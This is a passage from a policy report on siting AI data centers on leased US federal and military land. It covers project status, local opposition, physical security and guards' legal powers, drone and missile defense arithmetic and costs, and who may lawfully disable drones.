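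- Sierra Army Depot, California

These leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027. The Army prefers a power plant combined with a data center. It will consider a power plant alone, but not a data center alone. Developers would also have to keep the base supplied for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026).

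### Status of the projects

The power figures below are for the data centers and exclude the power plants that would supply them. The last column gives the date of the latest known stage or the deadline for proposals.

| Site | Developer | Planned power | Stage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | Developer selected, lease under negotiation | July 2026 |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Developer selected, lease not yet signed | August 2026 |
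| Portsmouth | Private partners | Promoted as the world's largest | Project announced, lease not yet signed | August 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | None | – | Proposals turned down for now | August 2026 |
| Idaho | – | – | Proposals invited | Due November 2025 |
| Fort Bliss | Carlyle | 100 MW at first, up to 3 GW | Developer selected, reports of a lease unconfirmed | December 2026 |
| Dugway | CyrusOne | 500 MW, according to opponents | Developer selected, no final deal | December 2026 |
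| Arnold | None | – | No bids | May 2026 |
| Edwards, Davis-Monthan, Robins, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst | – | At least 100 MW each | Proposals invited | October 2025 |
| Clear and two other Alaskan bases | – | – | Proposals invited | Due June 2026 |
| Nine Army bases | – | – | Open to proposals | Due January 2027 |

### Is federal land faster?

Speed is the main promise of Trump's order, and the Army has come closest to delivering it. The Army took less than four months to go from a request for proposals to its two selections, while the Energy Department took about eight months at Paducah and ten at Savannah River.

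Selection is an early step. The Paducah project, on federal land, should be complete in 2031 with 1.8 GW, while Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, on private land, should pass 2 GW in 2028. Parts of Paducah may open sooner, and one comparison can't settle whether building on federal land is faster, but this one gives no evidence that it is.

Leasing federal land adds a step because granting a lease is a federal decision subject to NEPA, which many projects on private land avoid. The agencies can shorten the review, but opponents could challenge a hurried one in court. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a law that overhauls federal permitting and could speed up large projects generally, including data centers. If it does, companies will have less reason to seek out federal land for a quick permit.

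### Who supplies the power

The Energy Department promotes its sites partly for their electrical connections. Paducah has spare transmission capacity, water, fiber and open land, but NextEra has to build 1.8 GW of generation there. At Savannah River, Amentum would build about twice as much generation as its data center needs. Both projects are supposed to supply surplus power to the grid, in line with a White House pledge to protect other customers from higher bills.

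The government leases land on military bases mostly to get electricity. This is clearest in the Army's nine-base solicitation, which requires a company leasing land to build a power plant but not a data center. The Air Force's claim on electricity during an outage serves the same purpose. These terms could attract a developer with a gas turbine on order, but they rule out one that hopes to draw power from the base.

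### Local opposition

Local opposition to data centers is widespread, though the agencies do not present federal land as a way around it. In an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll that Cook cites, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. In the November elections, voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to In These Times. An analyst quoted by CoStar calls limited community resistance an increasingly important factor in choosing a site, and many bases are far from any neighborhood.

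The planned site at Fort Bliss lies along the base's fence, next to homes, and residents have campaigned against it. At Fort Bragg, several possible locations are within half a mile of civilian housing. Even at remote Dugway, the Skull Valley Band fears that the data center will drain or contaminate its only source of water, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. The Army says in its fact sheet that the project's water and power systems will minimize the strain on public utilities.

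Federal ownership weakens some of the tools opponents normally use. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, called the Fort Bliss project a "strategic priority" and said the Army was looking for common ground with city leaders. According to The Texas Tribune, Army leaders were not asking whether residents wanted the data center. Tooele County, which contains both Dugway and the Tooele depot, recently adopted strict zoning rules for data centers, but it is unclear whether they would apply at the depot.

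State regulators can still refuse a power agreement, as they could at Paducah, and state and local governments can tax the tenant's interest in federal land, though not the land itself. A developer that generates its own electricity and uses the base's wells would need less from its neighbors, and the Fort Bliss project may do both. Those wells would still draw on the same aquifer as the city of El Paso, and the Army rates the water risk there as "extremely high" in its solicitation.

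### Security as a reason

Army officials make the strongest security argument. Major General Curtis Taylor, the commander at Fort Bliss, told reporters that data centers are essential to military power and that "we have to protect those servers," so it makes sense to build them on bases. This is a good reason to put the Army's own computing there, but it is weaker for the commercial part of the campus, unless the tenant trains a model that the government also wants to protect.

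Security seems to have had little influence on how the agencies chose sites and developers. Nuclear News does not list it among the criteria for the Energy Department's solicitations, although NNSA will evaluate security before it signs any agreement at Savannah River. The Air Force says it chose its five bases for market conditions, infrastructure and strategic importance. It would also prefer to move the base fence, where feasible, so that workers could reach the data center without passing through base security. That would make construction easier but leave the data center outside the protected perimeter, which is supposed to be one of the attractions of a base.

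At Fort Bliss, the Army selected a developer and a parcel before completing its antiterrorism and force protection assessments, according to Escobar, who has asked in a letter for a classified briefing on the threats to the site. The base is larger than Rhode Island, but Army representatives told Escobar that locations farther inside it could interfere with training and testing. Other bases may face the same conflict, because the interior is the safest place for a data center but also where the military is most likely to need the land.

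## Fences, guards and the authority to use force

Whether a data center on leased federal land sits behind a federal fence or federal guards protect it depends on where the parcel is and what the tenant negotiates.

### Who controls the gate

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) gives detailed security terms for Oak Ridge, though the department later turned down the bids. Neither of the two areas offered had access restrictions. The smaller area lies outside the fence of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a state highway runs through it. The larger area, at the former K-25 uranium plant, shares its roads with neighboring landowners and borders a museum with daily visitors.

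The lease would have covered only the land. A tenant who wanted government services, presumably including guards, would have had to negotiate for them. The tenant would also have paid for any fence the department thought necessary, and department staff had to be able to get through it in an emergency.

Bidders had to submit a plan for physical, computer and supply-chain security. The department would keep this plan under review and could demand changes or, if a serious risk remained, end the lease. It did not promise to supply any security itself. Security counted for little in the choice of a bidder, because it was one of 17 items in the project plan, and the department ranked the project plan among the two least important of its five factors, behind financial strength and the return to the government.

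Savannah River is less open. According to a contracting website's summary of NNSA's *Request for Proposals*, people working in a tenant's buildings would not need security clearances, but they would have to follow the site's badge rules to get in. A data center there would at least have a controlled outer boundary. But thousands of people work at the site, and a site badge alone should not give them access to the servers.

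The U.S. Department of Energy buys its own security at Paducah from a contractor, according to its *Paducah Infrastructure Support Services (PAD ISS)*. It has also offered to provide site services to a data center tenant for a fee, according to a summary of its *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. It is unclear whether those services include guards.

The Air Force would prefer to leave its tenants outside the base fence. At Fort Bliss, the lease determines who guards the commercial part, but its terms are not public. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the Army has considered an area at Fort Hood within half a mile of homes and businesses. A site there may have little standoff distance, the space between a protected asset and the nearest point an attacker can reach.

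Which police force answers an emergency call also depends on the land's jurisdiction. On land under exclusive federal jurisdiction, local police usually have no authority. Under concurrent jurisdiction, both federal and local police can act. On other federal land, the government has roughly the rights of an ordinary landowner, and the sheriff or city police enforce state law. A lease does not by itself change the jurisdiction, and parts of the same base can fall under different jurisdictions. A tenant who expects help within minutes needs to settle in advance which police force will respond.

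### Detection, delay and response

Fences and doors rarely stop determined intruders, but they slow them down. Guards can interrupt an attack only if the delay remaining after detection is longer than their response time.

Suppose that intruders want to wreck servers inside a building. They need one minute to cut the fence, two to cross the yard, four to force a door and three to reach and destroy the servers. An operator needs one minute to check an alarm on camera, and the guards need another five to arrive, so the response takes six minutes. These times are invented, but they show why the position of the sensors matters:

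| When the alarm goes off | Delay remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fence gives way | 9 minutes | Guards arrive with 3 minutes to spare |
| Intruders start to force the door | 7 minutes | Guards arrive with 1 minute to spare |
| The door opens | 3 minutes | Guards arrive 3 minutes too late |

A stronger door or guards stationed closer to the building would help, but a second fence outside the sensors would not, because nobody would know the intruders were cutting it.

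Sensors also miss some intruders. If the fence sensor detects 80% of intruders and a vibration sensor on the door detects half of the rest, the guards get a useful warning 90% of the time. A switch that reports an open door doesn't raise this figure because its warning comes too late. Even guards who arrive in time may lose the fight if the attackers outnumber or outgun them.

Outdoor equipment is much harder to protect. If the same intruders only wanted to blow up a chiller in the yard, they might need two minutes after cutting the fence to reach it and one more to place the explosive. The guards would arrive three minutes too late even if the fence alarm worked perfectly. The operator would have to put guards in the yard, add barriers around the chiller or detect people well before they reached the fence. None of these measures would stop someone from firing a rifle at the equipment from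 outside the fence, which is the main problem at substations.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, which stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, is on the same federal reservation as the parcels offered for data centers. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through Y-12's fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium storehouse. They painted slogans on the building and hammered on it.

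The Energy Department's inspector general issued a report a month later. The sensors had detected the activists, but guards were so used to false alarms that they responded poorly. A camera that should have shown the break-in had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the storehouse heard the hammering and thought it was maintenance work.

The fences and sensors had therefore largely worked. The failure was in checking the alarm, which takes one minute in the example above. When nobody can tell a real alarm from a false one, checking can use up all the delay that the fences provide. The activists did not get into the building, but attackers with explosives would have had time to try.

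The inspector general also blamed management. Federal officials had known about the backlog of repairs but believed that a new system of contractor oversight prevented them from intervening. Later that year, the inspector general found that guards at Y-12 had received test material before a security inspection. An investigation published in 2004 had similarly found that guards saw the plans for mock attacks in advance.

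Few data centers are likely to get a stronger perimeter than Y-12 had on paper. A tenant that relied on a government fence would also depend on the government to repair the security cameras.

### The nuclear model

The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, both base their security on a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The site must therefore plan for a particular kind of attack, whereas an instruction to provide "adequate security" would let the owner decide how much is enough.

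The department keeps the details of the threat it plans against secret and sets protection levels by what an attacker could steal or destroy. Nuclear weapons and large quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium get several layers of barriers and sensors. Protective forces, mostly contractor employees, guard them with military-style weapons and special response teams. Ordinary government property gets much lighter protection. A commercial data center would probably count as ordinary property under the existing scale, however much its chips cost, so the department would have to create a new category for it.

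The NRC publishes an outline of the attack that nuclear power plants must be ready for, but keeps the number of attackers secret. The outline describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, work in several teams, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. They may also have a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. Each plant needs at least ten armed responders on hand at all times.

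Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to test these defenses with mock attacks at least once every three years. The attackers use simulated weapons and try to reach enough safety equipment to cause a radiation release. Plants know the dates in advance, so the exercises test tactics better than everyday alertness. They still reveal problems that may not be apparent in a written plan. An earlier version of the program, in the 1990s, found significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants it tested.

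Data centers could copy the method, but their guards would have to protect much more equipment, spread over hundreds of acres, because a shutdown is part of the harm. Guards at a nuclear plant succeed if the reactor shuts down safely, even if it produces no electricity for months afterward. An attack on a reactor could also endanger the public in a way that the loss of a data center usually would not, so it is harder to justify placing the same burden on data centers.

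NRC rules do not require a nuclear plant's owner to defend it against attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The federal government is responsible for that defense. A data center guarded to the same standard might defeat a terrorist team but would still depend on the armed forces in a war.

### What the law lets guards do

Trespass on federal land is a federal crime, though often a minor one. On Energy Department land where the department has posted the required notices, a person who enters without permission faces only a fine if the land is open, but up to a year in jail if it is fenced or otherwise enclosed. The fence that a tenant has to pay for therefore also increases the maximum penalty for trespass.

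Entering a military base for an unlawful purpose, or returning after being ordered to stay away, is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Supreme Court applied this law to a protest area beside a public road that crosses Vandenberg Air Force Base, because the commander still had authority over the land. The same reasoning might cover a leased data center, but it would be weaker if the military had moved the fence and handed over most of its control.

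More serious charges depend on what the intruders meant to do. A jury convicted the Y-12 activists of sabotage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2015 because the government had not proved that they intended to harm the national defense. That law might be even harder to apply to someone who damages a company's servers, unless the military is using them.

Energy Department guards can carry guns and make arrests, but their arrest powers mainly cover crimes involving government property and violations of the Atomic Energy Act. A tenant's chips are private property, so the department would need to decide how far its guards could go to protect them. Its rules reserve deadly force for extreme necessity, such as protecting people from death or serious injury, or preventing the theft or sabotage of nuclear weapons and material. The rules don't list chips or model weights, so a guard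 could shoot an armed attacker who threatened someone's life but not a thief running away with a server.

**Military guards** have somewhat more authority to use force. Defense Department policy allows deadly force to protect property that the department has designated as vital to national security. The Army could plausibly designate its own section of the Fort Bliss data center, but would find it harder to justify designating the part Carlyle runs as a business.

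The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Commanders can still keep order on their own bases, so military police can detain an intruder and hand the person over to civilian authorities. They generally could not patrol a private campus off base. This is an advantage of military land, although a defendant might argue that soldiers who mainly guarded a company's property were serving no military purpose.

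**Private guards** get their powers mostly from state law. They can usually order trespassers to leave, use reasonable force and, in some circumstances, hold a suspect for the police. Most states do not let them use deadly force to protect property alone. Texas allows it against some property crimes, including arson, under certain conditions. On federal land, a tenant would also need the government's permission to bring in armed guards. Shooting down drones requires separate legal authority, which ordinary guards lack.

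### Tenants as a risk to the base

A data center also brings outsiders onto a base. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* that letting many people onto a base leaves "a lot of room for potential espionage, let alone sabotage." The concern is greatest at Edwards, where the Air Force tests aircraft and has offered land at seven sites. Construction alone could bring thousands of workers, and someone would have to vet them.

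An Air Force spokesperson replied that the service would take proper precautions "to protect the installation and its assets." This is a promise to protect the base from the data center, but it leaves open what the Air Force would do for the tenant. Moving the fence would sensibly address Pettyjohn's worry because the tenant's workers would have no reason to enter the base, but they could still watch test flights from next door. A site deep inside a base would give guards more time to react but bring private workers closer to training areas.

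Pettyjohn also fears that the government may never regain control of the land. Lenders will probably want the military to waive its right to revoke a lease early. Even when a lease ends on schedule, the military may find it hard to reclaim the land if it has come to depend on the computers there.

### What commercial sites do now

Some former officials and industry insiders want data center security to be closer to that of nuclear plants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Current security is well below that level. Commercial sites usually have guards, fences and cameras, and some also have biometric checkpoints or robot dogs. These measures suit sites where the usual intruder is a thief, a vandal or a protester. Federal law does not require an ordinary data center to show that its guards could defeat a trained assault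 team.

The owners mostly decide how much security to buy, and companies that share a building also have to agree on who is responsible for what. Salute, a company that provides guards and other services to data centers, told Bloomberg Government in April 2026 that inquiries about security had risen sharply within a few weeks. Salute profits from such demand, but its account is consistent with the timing of the strikes in the Gulf, which had happened the month before.

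When the FBI increased its contact with data center owners, the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new security rules for them. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) had already found that governments mostly treated AI data centers like any others, without specific cybersecurity requirements.

The government can require stronger security from its tenants without a new law. As the landlord, it could set a design basis threat and a maximum response time in each lease, and require regular mock attacks. At Oak Ridge, the U.S. Department of Energy asked for a security plan based on "existing standards" but did not specify a minimum number of guards or how quickly they had to respond.

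## Defending a site against drones and missiles

Fences and guards do not stop weapons that fly over them. Defenders have to detect a weapon, identify it, decide whether to shoot, hit it and check the result, often within a few minutes. American law also limits who may do this, with different rules for military bases and private land.

### From detection to a second shot

The curve of the Earth hides a drone flying at 50 meters from a radar on a 10-meter mast until the drone is about 40 kilometers away. Hills and buildings usually hide it for longer, and a small drone reflects so little that the radar may miss it until it is very close. If a site's operators first see a one-way attack drone at 15 kilometers, and it flies at 180 kilometers an hour, roughly the speed of Iran's Shahed-136, it will arrive in five minutes. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers an hour would cover the same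 distance in just over a minute.

The operators then have to identify what they have detected. Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, and most flights are legal, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Lawful drones usually have to broadcast their identity by radio through a system called Remote ID. An attacker would switch it off, but some careless hobbyists do too, so a missing signal does not prove that a drone is hostile.

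Next, someone with the authority to fire has to decide whether to do so, based on where the debris would fall and whether an airliner is nearby. In a war, a commander can close the airspace and decide in advance. In peacetime, each decision may take a minute or more.

Each gun or launcher can engage only a limited number of targets in the time available. If a gun needs 20 seconds per target, it can engage 15 drones in five minutes, but only three cruise missiles in their shorter flight. A two-minute delay in identifying the drones reduces the 15 to nine. The 20 seconds and the 15 kilometers are only illustrations, but they show that a site can run out of time with ammunition left.

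The last step is to check whether the target is down. Operators who have time to check before firing again can save a lot of ammunition.

### What each tool can stop

No single sensor finds every drone. Ernst, in *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, a guide for the industry, recommends combining several:

- **Remote ID receivers** are quick to install but miss drones that don't broadcast.
- **Radar** finds silent drones but needs a clear line of sight and careful tuning.
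- **Cameras** can show what a drone is carrying, though not in bad weather.
- **Microphones** are cheap but struggle with background noise, and a campus with rows of chillers and gas turbines is very noisy.

Ukraine has spread thousands of microphones across the country, so it can track a drone long before the target's own sensors would detect it. A single company could not easily build such a network.

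Jammers are the usual weapon against small drones. They drown out the pilot's radio link or the satellite navigation signal, and an ordinary commercial drone then lands, hovers or flies home. They do little against a drone that needs no radio link, such as one that trails a fiber-optic cable or steers by its own camera. Long-range attack drones mostly follow a preprogrammed route. Jamming their satellite navigation can push them off course, but many carry jam-resistant antennas and a backup that estimates position from the drone's own movement. A data center is an easy target for such a drone because its coordinates never change.

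Radar-directed guns that fire exploding shells work well against slow attack drones, and the ammunition is cheap. Their range is only a few kilometers, so a large campus needs several guns, and falling shells and fragments can endanger people and property below. The guns can't stop a ballistic missile.

Ukraine increasingly uses interceptor drones, small and fast aircraft that ram attack drones or explode beside them. The interceptors need radar to direct them and often a trained pilot, and they are too slow to catch most missiles.

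Guided missiles have the longest range. Small ones such as the Stinger, which a soldier can fire from the shoulder, work against drones, helicopters and some cruise missiles. The main American land-based defenses against ballistic missiles are Patriot, which hits them in the last seconds of flight, and THAAD, which hits them higher up. Most Patriot radars cover only one sector of the sky, so a low-flying drone can approach from behind.

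Lasers need only electricity for each shot, but they must hold the beam on one target for several seconds, and fog, rain and dust weaken the beam. A beam that misses can also endanger aircraft far behind the target. In February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) abruptly closed the airspace over El Paso for several hours. News reports traced the closure to a dispute over the use of a military anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss, where Carlyle plans its data center. The FAA has since completed a safety assessment of the military's laser, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

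High-power microwave weapons can disable several drones at once by overloading their electronics. They have a short range, and using one at a data center could also damage the servers.

Ernst exaggerates the danger in arguing that attackers could repeat the Bahrain strike with equipment sold online. A Shahed carries a warhead of around 50 kilograms, far more than a hobby drone can lift. But even a small drone could cause an outage, and most of the tools above are unavailable to a private company in the United States.

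### The arithmetic of leakers

Suppose that N drones attack, the defenders fire k shots at each, and each shot has a probability p of destroying its target. If the shots are independent, each drone survives with probability (1−p)^k. The expected number of drones that get through is therefore N(1−p)^k, and the chance that none gets through is (1−(1−p)^k)^N.

For 50 drones and shots that work 80% of the time, the results are:

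| Shots at each drone | Interceptors used | Expected leakers | Chance of no leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 150 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.08 | 92% |

If the defenders fire two interceptors at each drone, they stop 96% of the drones but will probably still take a hit. To be fairly sure of stopping every drone, they need four interceptors for each one. They can save interceptors by firing once at each drone, checking which ones survived, and firing again only at those. This takes about 60 interceptors, compared with 100 when firing two at every drone, and the same number of drones, two, get through.

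If 100 drones attack and the defenders have only 60 interceptors, firing one at each of 60 drones destroys 48. The 12 that survive and the 40 that are never fired at make 52 leakers. Firing two at each of 30 drones would be worse, leaving 71 leakers.

This is saturation, in which the attacker sends more weapons at once than the defenders can engage. Against 60 drones, the same 60 interceptors would have let 12 through. The 40 extra drones all get through because the defenders have no interceptors left, and even perfect interceptors would not change that. If the limit is instead how many targets the guns and launchers can handle at once, the attacker can saturate the defense with fewer drones by sending them all in the same minute.

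Decoys help the attacker too. If half of the 100 drones carry no warhead and the defenders can't tell which, about 26 armed drones get through. If the defenders could identify the decoys, they could fire at the 50 armed drones, check which ones survived, and use their last ten interceptors on those, and only about three would get through. In this example, identifying the decoys helps the defenders more than a large extra stock of interceptors would.

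Several assumptions in the formula flatter the defense:

- Shots fail independently. In practice, fog or a broken radar can spoil all of them together. If there is a 5% chance that the whole system is down, the expected number of leakers in the two-shot case rises from 2 to 4.4.
- The defenders detect every drone and never fire two interceptors at one target by mistake.
- The kill probability holds up. If it falls from 80% to 60%, two shots at each of 50 drones leave eight leakers.
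- Attackers don't go for the radar first.
- Debris from a destroyed drone does no harm.

However, the formula overstates the likely damage by giving equal weight to every drone or missile that gets through, because many drones that reach a site of several hundred acres will hit a parking lot or an empty roof.

### Interception rates in Ukraine and the Gulf

Most published interception rates come from the defender, which often has reasons to exaggerate. In 2025 the Ukrainian air force usually reported stopping 80% to 90% of Russian long-range drones. Its count included decoys without warheads and drones diverted by jamming, so the reported rate is not the share of armed drones that Ukraine shot down. Ukraine also restricts reporting on where weapons land, which makes the figures hard to check.

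Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop than drones. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for them had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September, after Russia apparently altered its missiles to maneuver in their final dive. The newspaper used Ukrainian air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group. Ukraine was asking its allies for more Patriots at the time, so it had less reason to hide poor results against ballistic missiles than against drones.

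The attack on Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, shows how an official count of intercepted missiles can mislead. In June 2025 President Trump said that Iran had fired 14 missiles at the base, and that the defenders had shot down 13 and let the last one go because it posed no threat. Satellite images later showed damage to a dome that housed communications equipment. Intercepting 13 of 14 missiles is still a very good result, but Iran had given warning of the attack.

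The 2026 war was a harder test. According to an Associated Press analysis cited by Newsweek, more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with US equipment through August. The analysis does not give an interception rate because it counts only hits, but it shows that drones and missiles often reached military sites, some of which were presumably among the best defended in the region.

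None of these rates can be used directly as p in the formula. A defender who fires two shots at every target and stops 90% of the targets has a kill probability of only about 68% per shot.

### What interceptors cost

A Shahed drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. The table compares the midpoint, $35,000, with rough prices per interceptor from US budget documents and press reports, most of which predate the war with Iran.

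| Interceptor | Mainly used against | Price of one | Multiple of the drone's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | Attack drones | $1,000–$5,000 | About a tenth |
| APKWS guided rocket | Attack drones | About $30,000 | About 1 |
| Coyote | Attack drones | About $100,000 | 3 |
| Stinger | Drones, aircraft, some cruise missiles | Over $400,000 | 12 or more |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | Ballistic and cruise missiles | About $4 million | 114 |
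| THAAD | Ballistic missiles | About $13 million | 370 |

Firing a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone makes sense if the drone would otherwise destroy $100 million of chips, but the defender soon runs out of missiles. Firing two missiles at each of 50 drones would use up 100 Patriot missiles worth about $400 million. Lockheed Martin made only about 620 of that type in 2025 for all its customers, although in January 2026 it agreed to raise output to 2,000 a year over seven years.

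The US government does not publish how many interceptors it has left. Press reports in 2025 said that American forces had fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of the total, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran that June. The war of 2026 reduced stocks further. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* acknowledges that the year's operations exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks." The bill would provide $32 billion for more interceptors, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*.

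American bases abroad, allies and the Navy will have first claim on interceptor missiles for years, so a data center in Kentucky is unlikely to get a Patriot battery while supplies are short. Guns, jammers and interceptor drones are a more realistic defense for a site there, though they leave it vulnerable to ballistic missiles.

### What national missile defense would cover

The United States has 44 large interceptors in Alaska and California. They protect the whole country, including data centers, but only against a few long-range ballistic missiles of the kind North Korea might launch. In January 2025 Trump ordered a broader system, now called Golden Dome, to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any country. The Senate Appropriations Committee would give it $9.4 billion in fiscal year 2027. The committee says the system's purposes include defending critical infrastructure,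 but it does not list the sites.

Even a large system would struggle against a full attack by Russia, which has more than 1,000 warheads on long-range missiles. By the formula above, two shots at each of 1,000 warheads would take 2,000 interceptors, and 40 warheads would still get through. Golden Dome could do more against a handful of cruise missiles from a submarine. These fly so low that radars and interceptors have to be fairly near the target, so a data center would be easier to defend if it stood close to a base that the system protected.

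Golden Dome would not stop small drones launched from nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 of them into Russia in trucks and launched them near several air bases, where they destroyed or damaged strategic bombers. Radar designed to detect missiles from overseas would not have helped. Stopping such an attack depends on who has the legal authority to act against drones in peacetime.

### Who may disable a drone

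Destroying a drone in the United States is normally a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, because the law treats drones as aircraft. Jamming a drone or taking over its controls can break radio and computer hacking laws. Even intercepting its control signals to locate it may violate wiretap law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. Agencies that are allowed to take these measures do so under exemptions from these laws.

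The military's exemption, 10 U.S.C. 130i, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, allows the secretary of defense to authorize troops, civilian staff and trained contractors to track, jam, seize or destroy drones that threaten a "covered facility or asset." It concerns peacetime security against drones. In a war, the armed forces could shoot down an enemy missile over private land as well.

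The Justice and Homeland Security departments have similar powers, and since December 2025 they have been able to use them to enforce the law or protect the public, not only at listed sites. The Energy Department also has authority, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*, but Congress wrote the law granting it for sites that store or use nuclear material. That law fits parts of Savannah River well, but it is less clear that it would cover a commercial data center at Paducah, which no longer enriches uranium.

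**Local police** gained powers to counter drones under the SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed as part of the defense authorization law of December 2025. Under a rule issued in July 2026, officers who take an online course may detect drones and warn their operators, but only those who complete a two-week course at the FBI's center in Huntsville, Alabama, may jam, seize or shoot down drones. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that an officer who has completed only the online course may not disable a drone even in an emergency.

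A police force also has to give the FBI 30 days' notice before any operation in which it may disable drones, and alert air traffic controllers within five minutes of switching the equipment on. For critical infrastructure, it can get a standing plan that lasts up to a year, so a data center could in principle have permanent police protection. But the Congressional Research Service counted only 61 trained officers in 46 agencies at the start of July 2026, and the FBI had given priority to cities hosting World Cup matches. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, the US Chamber of Commerce's response to the rule, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) say one center cannot train enough officers to protect critical infrastructure and call for more training sites. The Chamber represents companies that want this protection, but the small number of trained officers supports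 its complaint.

Radio interference is another obstacle. CTIA, the wireless industry's association, has asked regulators to reconsider four decisions on counter-drone equipment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA argues that one of the decisions conflicts with the Federal Communications Commission's own interpretation of jamming.

**Private operators** may watch for drones if they take care not to break wiretap laws, but they may not bring drones down. The police rule also excludes contractors, so a company can't gain the authority to do so by hiring a trained guard firm. The company can call the police, move staff indoors, start its backup generators and put up nets.

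Other countries are loosening such limits or considering it. European governments are considering whether to let utilities and infrastructure companies bring down drones (Defense News, *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones*, 2026). Russia recently allowed private firms to buy anti-drone equipment. But Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the state news service Vesti that businesses have nobody trained to use it and would still need the military to stop missiles.

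### Closing the airspace

A flight restriction makes it illegal to fly a drone over a site. It doesn't stop attackers, but it keeps innocent drones away, so defenders can treat any that remain with more suspicion when identifying threats.

A private company currently needs a government sponsor to get drone flights restricted over its site, according to Venable (2026). For a tenant on federal land, the agency that leases it the land is an obvious choice. In May, the FAA (2026) proposed a rule that would let companies apply directly, nearly ten years after Congress asked for such a process. Some approved commercial drones could still cross the site if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site's operator and crossed in the shortest practicable time.

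Under the proposal, a data center would qualify if its loss could have a "debilitating impact" on national security, government operations or several other industries, or if it carried at least one terabit of internet traffic per second. These criteria suit cloud and network hubs, but a campus that only trains models might not meet them, because interrupting a training run doesn't disrupt anything outside the campus. The proposal also covers power plants of at least 500 megawatts and substations of at least 500 kilovolts, so the gas plants planned for Paducah and Savannah River could qualify even if the data centers did not.

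Sites that the Defense Department owns or operates could apply for a stricter five-year version that requires permission from both the agency and the FAA for each drone flight. A leased tract might qualify because the military still owns the land. Neither version would give anyone a new right to detect, jam or shoot down drones.

### Whether a leased tract counts as covered

Until December 2025, a military site could be a covered facility only if it related directly to one of nine missions, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defense. Congress then added a broader category for the physical security of other property "owned, leased, or operated" by the Defense Department. A commercial data center on a base would have to meet three conditions to come under it:

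1. **Ownership.** The service still owns land that it leases out, so the tract itself should qualify, although the buildings and chips belong to the tenant.
2. **Closed to the public.** The public must not have regular, unrestricted access. Any fenced data center should meet this condition, even one outside the main base fence.
3. **Critical to national defense.** The secretary of defense has to decide this site by site and certify it to Congress, the attorney general and the secretary of transportation.

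The third condition is the difficult one. The Army's own section at Fort Bliss is a strong candidate. A mainly commercial data center, like those the Air Force wants, is a weaker candidate unless its models or computing become important to the military.

Some tenants may not need the new category. Edwards, Arnold and Dugway belong to the military's network of major test ranges, which was already on the list of missions, and Clear in Alaska has a missile defense radar. Where a base has covered status, its commander could probably treat a drone over the data center as a threat to the base. The Defense Department's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* strengthens that case because it has allowed commanders since December 2025 to act beyond the fence line and to count unauthorized surveillance as a threat. A tenant outside the fence therefore loses less protection from drones than from intruders.

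The new policy also lets the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force decide which facilities to cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026). The same officials approve the leases. A service that wants tenants could offer to cover their facilities, or at least tell them before they sign whether it will.

A site can have covered status and still lack working counter-drone defenses. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) found that a large percentage of installations lacked approval to use counter-drone equipment. Bases had to buy and test the equipment before they could apply for approval. The rules were spread across more than 20 policy documents, some of which contradicted each other, and the Pentagon's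 lists of covered sites did not match those kept by the services. Most of the investigation predated the December policy, which replaced about ten of the older memos, so the situation may have improved. Meanwhile, reported drone flights over bases rose from 230 to about 420 a year.

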